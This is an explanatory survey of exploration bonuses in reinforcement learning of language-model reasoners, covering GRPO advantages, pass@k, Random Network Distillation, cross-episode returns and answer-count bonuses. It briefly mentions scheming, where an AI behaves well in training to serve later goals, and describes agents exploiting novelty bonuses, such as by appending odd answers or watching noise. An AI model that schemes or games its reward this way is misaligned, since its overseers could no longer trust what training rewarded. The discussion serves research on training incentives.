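# Novelty, count and diversity bonuses in reinforcement learning of language model reasoners

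## How language models are trained by reinforcement, and what an exploration bonus is

Novelty, count and diversity bonuses are extra rewards that researchers add when training language models by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers used this training to turn text predictors into reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of working before they answer a question in mathematics or programming. In the simplest form of the training, the score depends only on whether the answer is right. A bonus raises the score for an answer, or a way of reaching one, that is new or unlike the model's other attempts. The idea is older than language models and comes from work on simpler learning agents, many of which played video games.

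### From a prompt to a reward

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the situation, or state, is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. An action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the next state is the same text with that token appended. When a model simply answers a question, the only randomness is in its choice of tokens. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or last action.

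The model usually receives a single reward, at the end of its response. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form, called a verifiable reward, in which a program returns 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. In mathematics the program compares the answer with a known solution, and in coding it runs tests. Comparing mathematical answers can be difficult, so *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used a language model to rewrite problems to have whole-number answers. For example, a problem whose answer had the form (a + √b)/c would ask for a + b + c instead. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a bad argument that reaches the right number still receives a 1.

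An episode is the stretch of interaction over which rewards are added up and credited to the actions taken. The sum credited to an action is its return:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here R is the reward at each later step, and γ, the discount factor, shrinks rewards that come late. For language models an episode is usually one rollout, and according to Yang and colleagues nearly every training framework sets γ to 1. With a single reward at the end, every token in a rollout therefore has the same return, 1 or 0. The sum stops at the rollout's last token, so rewards from later rollouts don't count toward that return.

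### Comparing rollouts within a group

Raising each token's probability in proportion to its return is noisy, because a reward of 1 means little on a problem the model always solves. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, which is roughly the expected score. The difference, called the advantage, determines how much a training step raises the probability of a rollout or action, or lowers it if the advantage is negative.

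Proximal Policy Optimization, the older standard method, gets its baseline from a second network that is typically about as large as the model. Researchers at DeepSeek dropped that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of rollout i is

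A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

and every token in the rollout gets that same number. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 rollouts per question; the *DAPO* team sampled 16.

Take a group of four in which one rollout is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The other cases work the same way:

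| Correct rollouts out of four | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

If a share p of the group is correct, each correct rollout gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p), so a lone success among sixteen gets about +3.87. GRPO therefore already gives a larger advantage to success on problems the model rarely solves. But two correct rollouts in the same group get the same advantage, even if one repeats a standard method and the other uses a method the model had never tried.

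When no rollout is correct, every reward equals the mean, so the standard deviation is zero and the formula gives an advantage of 0/0. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that implementations either add a small constant to the denominator or skip the group. Both give an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the correctness reward on that prompt. Groups with no correct rollout are common on hard problems. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, all sixteen rollouts in a group will fail about 85% of the time.

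*DAPO* discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding this step to its other changes raised the model's score from 42% to 50% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. The step makes better use of each update but does little for the hardest problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that these prompts are the most likely to yield no signal and drop out when the group size is fixed, which shifts training towards problems of medium difficulty.

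### Two ways to score a model

Researchers report the results of such training with two measures, and one can rise while the other falls. The first is mean@k, the average success rate over k attempts at each problem. *N-GRPO* (2026) uses it with 32 attempts, and the AIME scores above are also averages of this kind. The second is pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k to test Codex, an early code-writing model, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

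The k does different work in the two measures. In mean@k more attempts only make the estimate steadier, whereas in pass@k they raise the score. If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice p is unknown, and substituting the observed success rate gives a biased estimate. Researchers usually draw n ≥ k samples, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the probability that k samples picked at random from the n include at least one correct sample.

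Training can raise a model's average success rate while lowering its pass@64. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves one half the time and the other 5% of the time. Its average success rate, or pass@1, is 27.5%, and its pass@64 is about 98%, since 64 tries are nearly always enough for both. Training then raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% but lowers it on the second to 0.1%. The average rises to 45%, while pass@64 falls to about 53%. The model is now better for a user who sees one answer but worse for a user who can check 64. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of coverage.

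Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models when they compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards, across mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models solved more at large k. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained counterpart. Because so many attempts could produce correct answers by luck, the researchers read the working for the hardest grade-school problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one rollout had reached the answer by valid reasoning. They concluded that training had made the model better at finding solutions already within its reach, but had not taught it new ones.

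The second half of that conclusion is disputed. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@k cannot settle it. Correctness training raises p, the success rate on a problem, but when k is large, pass@k hardly responds to p once p is no longer tiny. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 8 already has a pass@256 indistinguishable from 1, so further updates on it cannot raise its pass@256 but can still make the model worse at other problems. In one of the paper's runs, fifteen more passes through the training problems moved pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. The model can therefore learn something new while its total coverage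 shrinks, and the shrinkage itself is not disputed.

Exploration became a concern because training can reinforce only the correct reasoning that a model samples, as *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) notes, and training on correctness alone makes those samples less varied. A correct solution that is already likely is sampled more often, so it gets reinforced more and becomes likelier still, while equally correct alternatives become less likely. GRPO adds to this effect because, to keep training stable, it limits how much it encourages a token's probability to grow in one update. The limit is commonly a factor of 1.2, so a token at 1% has room to rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% has no effective ceiling. The *DAPO* team saw nearly identical responses within some groups in their early runs. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found that the loss of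 variety spreads even to questions the model has not yet solved, where varied attempts are most needed.

### Paying for novelty

An exploration bonus is a direct attempt to push the other way. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, define it as a term added to the task reward: the agent learns from e + i, where e is what the task pays and i is what novelty pays. The simplest version counts visits. If the agent has been in state s a total of n(s) times, then

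i = 1/√n(s)

The bonus on the nth visit is 1/√n, so it is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) note in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that uncertainty about an action's outcome shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the square root makes the bonus track how much the agent still has to learn about that action. Some researchers have used 1/n, but that shrinks too fast to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

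Designers multiply the bonus by a small weight so that it does not outweigh the task reward. Bellemare and colleagues used a weight of 0.05 on Atari games, and their agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which most earlier agents scored close to zero. They had to estimate the counts because the same screen rarely comes up twice. Two long rollouts from a language model likewise almost never match token for token, so anyone who wants to count the model's "visits" must first decide what makes two rollouts the same.

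Suppose the designer counts final answers. In the earlier group of four with no correct rollout, one wrong answer is appearing for the first time, and the other three rollouts share an answer that now has a count of four. The bonuses are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. If the designer adds them to the reward before GRPO normalises it, the advantages are +1.73 for the new answer and −0.58 for the others, just as if the new answer had been correct. Shrinking the bonus a hundredfold would barely change this, because the standard deviation shrinks with it. The bonus therefore trains the model strongly towards the new wrong answer, using a group that would otherwise have taught it nothing. Song and colleagues add their bonus after the normalisation, so the designer can control its strength.

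Entropy regularisation, a common alternative, rewards randomness in the model's choice of the next token. It keeps no record of past outputs, so choosing randomly between the same two words is rewarded as much the thousandth time as the first.

A count bonus needs a record that lasts from one rollout to the next. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) defines the count as all of the agent's visits to a state up to the present. A bonus can compare an answer with everything the model has produced over weeks of training and still be credited only to the tokens of the rollout that contains it, so a lasting record does not necessarily teach the model to value later rollouts. Burda and colleagues trained their game-playing agents with a non-episodic return, in which novelty found after "game over" still counted towards actions taken before it. Such training can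 favour an action because it leads to something new in a later episode. Do any of the novelty rewards and lasting memories that researchers have given language models since 2024 create the same pressure, and have any been used to train the most capable models?

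## How classic curiosity agents were rewarded for novelty in later episodes

The game-playing agents that learned to value novelty after "game over" used a method called Random Network Distillation, or RND, which Burda and colleagues developed at OpenAI in 2018. RND measures novelty by the error of a neural network instead of a visit count, and researchers have since adapted it to language models. In this literature an episode is one game, from the opening screen to "game over", whether or not the return stops there. (Writers on scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training to serve its own later goals, use "episode" for the whole span over which training assigns credit.)

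### A bonus made from prediction error

RND adds two networks to the one that chooses the agent's actions. The target network gets random weights at the start and keeps them. It turns each screen s into a list of numbers, f(s), that mean nothing in particular. The predictor network trains on the screens the agent has seen, and its task is to output the same numbers. The bonus for reaching a screen is the predictor's squared error there:

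i = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

where f̂(s) is the predictor's output.

Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. The predictor's error is therefore large on a screen unlike any the agent has seen, and it shrinks as the agent sees more screens of that kind, much as a count bonus would. The predictor's weights serve as the novelty record, and they carry over between games, so the record covers the whole training run.

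A good enough predictor could learn to copy the target even on screens the agent has never visited, and the bonus would then vanish everywhere. Burda and colleagues tested for this on images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on zeros mixed with a varying number of examples of one other digit, then measured the error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose, so ordinary training did not generalise far enough to remove the bonus.

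### The noisy-TV problem

Many earlier curiosity agents predicted the next screen rather than random numbers, and earned a bonus when they got it wrong. But if the next screen depends on chance, the error never goes away, and an agent can collect bonuses forever by watching static on a television. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* by putting a television in a 3D maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

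In RND, the correct prediction depends only on the screen in front of the agent, so chance does not affect it. To test how much this matters, Burda and colleagues built a second agent that differed only in having to predict features of the next screen. Its final average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* was 400, compared with 8,152 for RND. By the end of training, it was moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat the previous action at random a quarter of the time, so when the agent was near a doorway, it was impossible to predict which room it would be in after the next step.

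RND is still vulnerable to noise that makes every screen look new. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, built a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step. An RND agent learned to avoid the walls, because touching them ended the episode, but it did not learn to explore, because staying alive was enough to supply new screens. Their own agent explored the same maze thoroughly. It measured novelty with a network trained to infer which action had led from one screen to the next, and wall colours don't help with that inference. Another remedy is to reward improvement in the predictions instead of error, since predictions of pure noise never improve. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* described this approach as needing too much computation to scale up, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) revived it and reported steadily widening exploration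 on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Count bonuses can also favour unfamiliar observations over learning anything. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this for a very simple machine. At startup, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether its alarm will ever ring but switches off a display. If the agent skips the inspection, the display stays on and shows random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. Over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises a standard count bonus skips the inspection. So does every policy that maximises a discounted reward for surprising observations. The proof applies to policies that maximise these rewards perfectly, which a trained agent may not do.

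### Crediting novelty past "game over"

Burda and colleagues trained their main agents on both a task return and a non-episodic bonus return. The task return added up points in the game and stopped at "game over". The bonus return continued into the next game, and the training algorithm treated that game's opening screen as just another step.

Training updates the agent before all future bonuses have arrived, so it adds up the bonuses from a stretch of play and estimates the rest with a value function, which predicts the return from a given screen. When a game ends, an episodic return replaces that estimate with zero, while a non-episodic return uses the estimated value of the new game's opening screen.

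The case for counting novelty in later episodes towards an agent's return rests partly on an imagined player, Alice, who suspects that a tricky manoeuvre leads to a secret room. She will probably lose the game trying, but success would satisfy her curiosity. If her future return dropped to zero at "game over", she might be far too cautious. Her real loss from dying is the time she spends replaying the early part of the game, which no longer interests her much.

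A second argument comes from the large-scale study, in which Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone. They removed the signal that marks the end of a game because it helps agents, and they wanted to know what curiosity could achieve without help. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent rewarded only with +1 for every step it stays alive can get a high score. Without the signal, the agents still mostly avoided dying, because death sent them back to the start, where they could already predict what would happen.

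It would be risky to also carry the task return across episodes, because an agent could collect some points near the start of the game, deliberately lose, and repeat this indefinitely. A novelty bonus is harder to exploit this way because it shrinks with repetition.

To keep the two rules apart, RND gives the agent two value estimates, one for each return, and adds them:

V = V_E + V_I

where E stands for the task (extrinsic) reward and I for the bonus (intrinsic) reward. This works because a return is a sum, so it splits cleanly into a task part and a bonus part. Each part can have its own discount factor as well as its own treatment of "game over". When both returns stopped at the end of the game, two estimates worked no better than one.

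The discount factor limits how much the next game contributes to the bonus return. In the team's main experiments it was 0.99 for the bonus, so novelty 500 actions away carried less than 1% of its full weight. The agent chose an action every four frames, so 500 actions took about half a minute of play. The bonus return therefore included novelty from the next game, but little from beyond its opening.

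### What it changed in *Montezuma's Revenge*

In the clearest test, agents trained only on the bonus, with no task reward, explored more rooms and scored more points when their return continued past "game over" than when it stopped there. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 increased the number of rooms again, and one run found 21 of the 24 on the first level. All these agents tracked novelty with the same kind of predictor, whose weights were kept for the whole training run, so the comparison isolates the effect of the return.

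With the task reward added, the non-episodic agents still explored more rooms, but the gap was smaller and the average score was about the same. Burda and colleagues suggest that the task reward was already preserving useful behaviour. A longer horizon for the bonus also no longer helped. Raising the task reward's discount factor to 0.999 greatly improved the agents, but then raising the bonus's discount factor to the same value made them worse. For this one game, there is fairly good evidence that counting novelty bonuses from later episodes helps exploration, but only weak evidence that it improves the score.

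Even within a single game, the agents rarely gave up an immediate reward for novelty much later. The first level has six doors but only four keys, and each key can be used once. To finish the level, the agent must open the two final doors, so it has to leave two easier doors shut even though opening them would bring an immediate reward. The RND agents found this strategy only occasionally. The researchers concluded that the method could not coordinate decisions over long periods.

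Results on *Montezuma's Revenge* also may not carry over well to other games. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared several bonuses using the same learning algorithm and amount of experience. On five of six games known to be hard to explore, the bonuses did about as well as a simple agent that sometimes acts at random.

### When later episodes are worth preparing for

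Suppose an agent can play safe and collect novelty worth 3. Or it can try a risky jump, which half the time leads to a secret room worth 4 and half the time ends the game. (Assume that the safe route and the secret room both last long enough for discounting to erase whatever follows them.) If death counts as zero, the jump is worth

½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2

and training favours playing safe. If the return continues and a restart is worth 2.5, the jump is worth

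½ × 4 + ½ × 2.5 = 3.25

and training favours the jump. The preference flips once a restart is worth more than 2. It can flip back, too, because the opening rooms grow familiar and a restart loses value.

The agent in this example takes a risk partly because of novelty in a later game, so a training pressure does cross the boundary between games, but it is a narrow one. The game resets to the same opening whatever the agent did before, so an action can change when the next game starts but not what is in it. The non-episodic return mainly changes how much return the agent loses by dying. It gives the agent no reason to leave a door unlocked for the next game, because the door will be locked again.

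The predictor does persist through the reset, so an agent that stayed out of a room in one episode would keep that room's novelty for a later one. In principle, training could teach the agent to ration novelty this way. In practice, RND provides little signal for learning this, because the predictor's weights change only between batches of experience and the value estimate depends on the screen, not on those weights. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* describes a related problem with novelty bonuses in general. The record of past experience that determines the bonus changes as the agent acts, but the agent can't see that record, so its rewards change for reasons it can't observe. The paper's solution was to show the agent the record, which improved several kinds of bonus.

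An agent benefits from preparing for later episodes only if its return includes their rewards and its current actions can change what those episodes offer. For example, an agent might pick object A or object C once in each of two episodes. C always gives a reward of 0.25. A gives either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its value stays the same in both episodes. If the agent remembers the first episode, it can try A first to learn its value. If A gives +1, the agent picks it again, for a total of 2; if A gives −1, it switches to C, for a total of −0.75. The average total is 0.625, which is higher than the 0.5 from picking C twice.

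| | Credit for picking A first | Credit for picking C first | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return stops after the first episode | 0 | 0.25 | C |
| Return covers both episodes, but the agent remembers nothing | 0.25 | 0.5 | C |
| Return covers both episodes, and the agent remembers | 0.625 | 0.5 | A |

The same reasoning applies when an action changes later episodes by means other than memory, for example if picking A unlocks a door that stays unlocked.

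*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) reproduces the last two rows within a single episode. In its experiment, an agent must find an invisible path by trial and error. Each wrong step sends it back to the start, like a "game over", but the path stays the same and the return keeps accumulating. Adding a novelty bonus raised the success rate from 17% to 63% for an agent with a strong memory network and from 14% to 18% for one with an older memory design, but lowered it from 6% to zero for one with no memory. The bonus led agents to try more squares, which helped only if they could remember which squares were safe.

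The choice between A and C is a small version of a task from Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*. Their agents went through many episodes in which the objects kept their values. As is usual in reinforcement learning, an agent could not carry information about the objects from one episode to the next. The researchers therefore trained a second network to set the bonus based on the agent's whole history across episodes, and adjusted it to maximise the task reward over the agent's lifetime. The network learned to send agents to A and C in the first few episodes, then back to whichever gave more reward. When the researchers instead trained it on the return from single episodes, a disappointing first visit to A counted only as a loss, and the network did worse in three of their four environments.

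In one environment, objects A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalise the object that was currently best, which weakened the agent's habit in time for the change. This prepared the agent for later episodes, even though the return that trained its policy stopped at the end of each episode. Only the reward network learned from the lifetime return. An agent can therefore have a cross-episode incentive even when its return stops at the episode boundary, because the reward can already reflect later episodes.

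### Lifelong and episodic bonuses

A lifelong novelty bonus, which some papers call global, compares a state with everything the agent has seen. An episodic bonus compares it only with earlier states in the current episode, and the record is cleared before the next one. Either bonus can be used with a return that stops at the end of the episode or one that continues into later episodes.

The two choices are easy to mix up because "non-episodic" can describe either the record or the return. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) tested a "non-episodic" version of its method, in which the record covered the agent's whole lifetime, and found it significantly worse on a set of dungeon tasks. This doesn't conflict with the result from Burda and colleagues, who use the word to describe the return.

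Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, worked out when each kind of record helps. Their lifelong bonus was the usual count bonus, 1/√N. Their episodic bonus paid 1 for the first visit in an episode and nothing afterwards. They also tried multiplying the two. The table gives average rewards, where 1 is close to perfect:

| Task | What the bonus counts | Number of different maps | Lifelong | Episodic | Product |
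|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | positions | 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 | – |
| MultiRoom | positions | 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 | – |
| MultiRoom | positions | 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 | – |
| MultiRoom | positions | unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| MultiRoom | on-screen messages | unlimited | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| KeyRoom | on-screen messages | unlimited | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Corridors | positions | 1 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

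In MultiRoom, the agent must cross several rooms with walls of lava to reach a goal. When the map changes every episode, a lifelong count of positions fails because visits to the top-left corner of old maps use up the bonus for that corner, even if the goal is there on the current map. Counting the game's messages instead solves the problem, because "The door opens!" is a sign of progress on every map.

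Episodic bonuses fail in a different way. If an environment has several corridors, each long enough to fill an episode, and only one ends in a reward, every corridor earns the same episodic bonus. The agent can then go down the same dead end in every episode without losing any bonus. A lifelong bonus shrinks as the agent repeats a corridor, so the agent moves on to another. Henaff and colleagues conclude that lifelong bonuses work when the same things are valuable in every episode, and that episodic bonuses work when they are not. Which case applies can depend on what the designer chooses to count.

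The pattern also held in tasks where the agent sees only images. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is the same game every time, the lifelong RND bonus did well and the episodic bonus did poorly. In simulations of many different homes, the order was reversed. The product of the two bonuses nearly matched RND on *Montezuma's Revenge* and beat it in the homes, but did worse there than the episodic bonus alone. Multiplying seems to work better than adding because a lifelong bonus shrinks over training while an episodic one does not, so the episodic bonus eventually dominates the sum. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, later found RND almost useless in another set of tasks with maps that keep changing, where most of the episodic methods they tried did fairly well.

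*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia et al.) had already combined a lifelong record of novelty with a record for each episode. A lifelong bonus eventually runs out, and then the agent gets no bonus for returning to a familiar place, even if that place leads somewhere new. So the agent also keeps a memory of the current episode and clears it when the next one begins. The episodic bonus is 1/√n, where n is an approximate count based on how closely the current screen resembles its nearest neighbours in that memory. The agent multiplies this bonus by a lifelong novelty factor from RND, which ranges from 1 to 5. It therefore still earns a bonus the first time it reaches a place in a new episode, even if it has been there thousands of times before.

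In a simple version of the agent, adding the lifelong factor raised the score on *Montezuma's Revenge* from about 3,000 to 8,700. On *Pitfall!*, the agent averaged 15,200 without it and 9,400 with it, though scores varied so much across the three runs that the difference may be chance. If the drop is real, the researchers suggest it may be because rooms in *Pitfall!* look alike, so a new room earns little extra reward, while an on-screen timer supplies novelty unrelated to exploration.

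### Three questions for later methods

Each novelty method for language models raises three questions, and the answer to one doesn't settle the others.

1. How long does the novelty record last? It may cover one rollout, one group of rollouts or the whole of training. This decides what counts as new.
2. How far does the return reach? It may stop at the end of the rollout or include rewards from later ones. This decides which rewards an action gets credit for.
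3. Can earlier rollouts affect later ones? They might do so through a memory, a saved file or a choice of starting point. If they can't, there is nothing to prepare.

One episode can affect later ones even when no return includes rewards from more than one episode. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes Go-Explore, a method that keeps an archive of the places it has reached in a game. It picks one, restores the game to that point, takes random actions, and adds anything new to the archive. What happens in one episode therefore determines where later episodes can begin. But no policy is learning during this phase, so no action gets credit for anything. A policy learns only afterwards, by imitating the best routes. That policy averaged about 43,800 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, nearly four times the previous best under the same rules.

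RND, by contrast, keeps its record throughout training and counts returns past "game over", but the game starts afresh each time. An agent has an incentive to prepare for later episodes only if its earlier rollouts can affect later ones. Its return must also cover those later rollouts, or its reward must already take them into account, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

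## Bonuses for rarely seen answers and reasoning states

A language model almost never writes the same long solution twice, but it often reaches the same final answer. Song and colleagues therefore adapted the count bonus to final answers. Others count states inside the reasoning, using a network that assigns similar counts to similar pieces of text.

### How narrowing spreads to unsolved problems

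Song and colleagues began by treating a training run as a series of samples. A run that samples 16 rollouts per problem in each of 20 passes through the training problems makes 320 attempts at each one, so it can be compared with an untrained model that also gets 320 attempts. They made this comparison with two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems. The model in training solved more problems at first, but its progress slowed, and by the end it had solved fewer of the training problems than the untrained model had with the same number of attempts.

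The trained model gave fewer distinct answers than the untrained model even on problems it had never solved. When every attempt at a problem fails, rewarding correctness gives the model nothing to learn from on that problem, so if it learned each problem separately, it should still answer as the untrained model would. The narrowing must therefore have spread from the problems it had solved.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, explain how this can happen. All problems share one set of weights, so an update that makes one solution likelier also shifts the probability of solutions to other problems. If the model trains on solution y to problem x, the effect on solution y′ to problem x′ is roughly

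Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ η · K · A

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of y, and K measures how far the two solutions pull the weights in the same direction. If K is negative, rewarding y makes y′ less likely. The researchers collected correct solutions from the untrained model and tracked their probability during training. It kept falling even as average accuracy rose, and after about 300 steps pass@256 was below that of the untrained model. The more interference they measured between two checkpoints, the more pass@128 tended to drop.

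More sampling may not recover the lost solutions. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) followed 150 problems through a training run. The model solved 91 of them at step 50, but by step 275 it could no longer solve 33 of those, even with 2,048 attempts each. On the 58 it still solved, its coverage of the possible solutions fell from 56% to 29%.

### Counting final answers

Final answers are few enough to count. Even with a large number of samples, the untrained models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per problem on average, treating mathematically equivalent answers as the same. Song and colleagues used the bonus

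b(x, a) = min(1, √(1/N(x, a)))

where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given answer a to problem x since training began. (The minimum only matters when the count is zero.) They multiplied the bonus by 0.1 or 0.2 and added it to the advantage.

A model can easily exploit such a bonus by reasoning as usual and then writing down a strange number. To prevent this, the researchers left the tokens of the final answer out of the update. The bonus can then make a line of reasoning more likely, but it can't directly teach the model to put a different answer at the end of the same reasoning.

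With this plain bonus, the models solved more training problems than with GRPO alone, especially on the harder set. In testing, only one of the four combinations of model and training set improved clearly, and the Qwen model's best pass@1 fell slightly on both sets, for example from 40.3% to 39.7%.

Song and colleagues suspect that the plain bonus hurts performance on new problems because it keeps encouraging the model to repeat answers that have already failed. The theory behind count bonuses assumes noisy rewards, like those of a slot machine, which may pay on the next try after a loss. But a wrong answer to a mathematics problem will always be wrong, and the plain bonus for repeating it stays positive.

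Their remedy was to subtract a baseline, so that familiar answers get a penalty. They first tried the average bonus of the other rollouts in the group, but that can reward an answer that is hardly new. If seven rollouts give an answer with a count of 100 and the eighth gives one with a count of 64, the eighth still gets 0.125 − 0.1 = +0.025. A constant baseline avoids this:

| Times the model has given the answer | Plain bonus | With baseline 0.5 | With baseline 1 |
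|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 16 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 100 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

They used 0.5 for the harder problems and 1 for the easier ones. At 1, the "bonus" never rewards anything and only discourages repetition.

The penalty also applies to correct answers, which the model repeats more and more as it learns. After weighting, the penalty is at most 0.2. In a group of eight with seven correct rollouts, each correct one has an advantage of +0.38, which outweighs the penalty. But if all eight are correct, the advantage from correctness is zero, and the penalty alone would train the model away from the right answer. Song and colleagues therefore set the bonus to zero for such groups.

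Subtracting the same number from every rollout's bonus leaves the average update unchanged, so it isn't obvious why a constant baseline should help. Part of the reason may be the exception for all-correct groups, since removing the penalty from these groups works as a small extra reward for getting everything right.

### Exploring over a whole run or within one group

A bonus based on the whole training run doesn't guarantee that the model's attempts will vary at any one time. Suppose 17 is the answer with the lowest count. The model can collect the largest bonus by answering 17 in all eight rollouts, then switching to another answer at the next step. It would cover many answers during training, but a user who sampled it 32 times would get little variety.

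Song and colleagues call this kind of bonus historical exploration. They compared it with batch exploration, which looks only at the current group and penalises each rollout in proportion to how many others give the same answer:

b_i = −(number of other rollouts with the same answer) / n

If five rollouts in a group of eight agree, each of the five gets −4/8 = −0.5, and a rollout with a unique answer gets 0. Giving unique answers a bonus of 1 instead made no meaningful difference. Batch exploration can fail because a model could give the same eight distinct answers at every step, never getting a penalty and never trying a ninth answer.

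On unsolved problems, a group of eight answers contained 4.8 distinct ones on average with GRPO, 4.9 with the historical bonus and 5.4 with the batch penalty. The historical bonus therefore barely changed how varied the model's answers were at any one time. Over the whole run, however, the model solved more training problems and produced more distinct answers with the historical bonus than with the batch penalty.

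The next table shows test results at the end of training, averaged over the four combinations of model and training set. The tests were school competition problems, and the researchers repeated each run with three random seeds.

| Bonus | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 29.8% | 48.3% |
| Historical, plain | 30.1% | 49.4% |
| Historical, mean baseline | 31.2% | 49.4% |
| Historical, constant baseline | 32.0% | 49.4% |
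| Batch | 31.5% | 51.0% |

The constant baseline is best for a single attempt and the batch penalty is best for 32 attempts, but neither gain is large, and neither method fully stops the narrowing. For the Llama model on the harder training set, pass@32 with GRPO peaked at 47.4% and ended at 36.2%. It ended at 39.3% with the constant baseline and 41.0% with the batch penalty.

Another experiment used 996 problems that the Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts before training. Both kinds of bonus helped it solve more of these than GRPO did, and by a wider margin than on the ordinary training sets. But training on these 996 problems did not meaningfully improve results on the test problems with any of the methods. A bonus can evidently help a model find rare solutions that do little to improve its performance on other problems.

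### When counting answers is enough in theory

Song and colleagues also studied their bonus in a bandit, a simplified model like a row of K slot machines. Each machine stands for one complete line of reasoning and leads to one of m final answers. Machines that lead to the same answer give the same average reward. The learner's regret is the reward it loses over T tries by not choosing the best machine every time.

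Regret generally depends on K, which is astronomically large, when ideally it would depend on m instead, which might be 50. If only one machine leads to the right answer, and trying one machine gives no information about the others, the learner may have to try a large share of them. In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to K or T, whichever is smaller.

To get a better result, the researchers assumed that once the learner has seen an answer, it knows every machine that leads there and can choose or avoid all of them. Under that assumption, which they call strong generalisation, regret grows no faster than √(mT log T). They acknowledge that this is idealised. In a weaker version, seeing an answer lets the learner rule out only a fraction ρ of the machines that lead to it, and the bound becomes roughly

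(1 − ρ)/p + √(mT log T)

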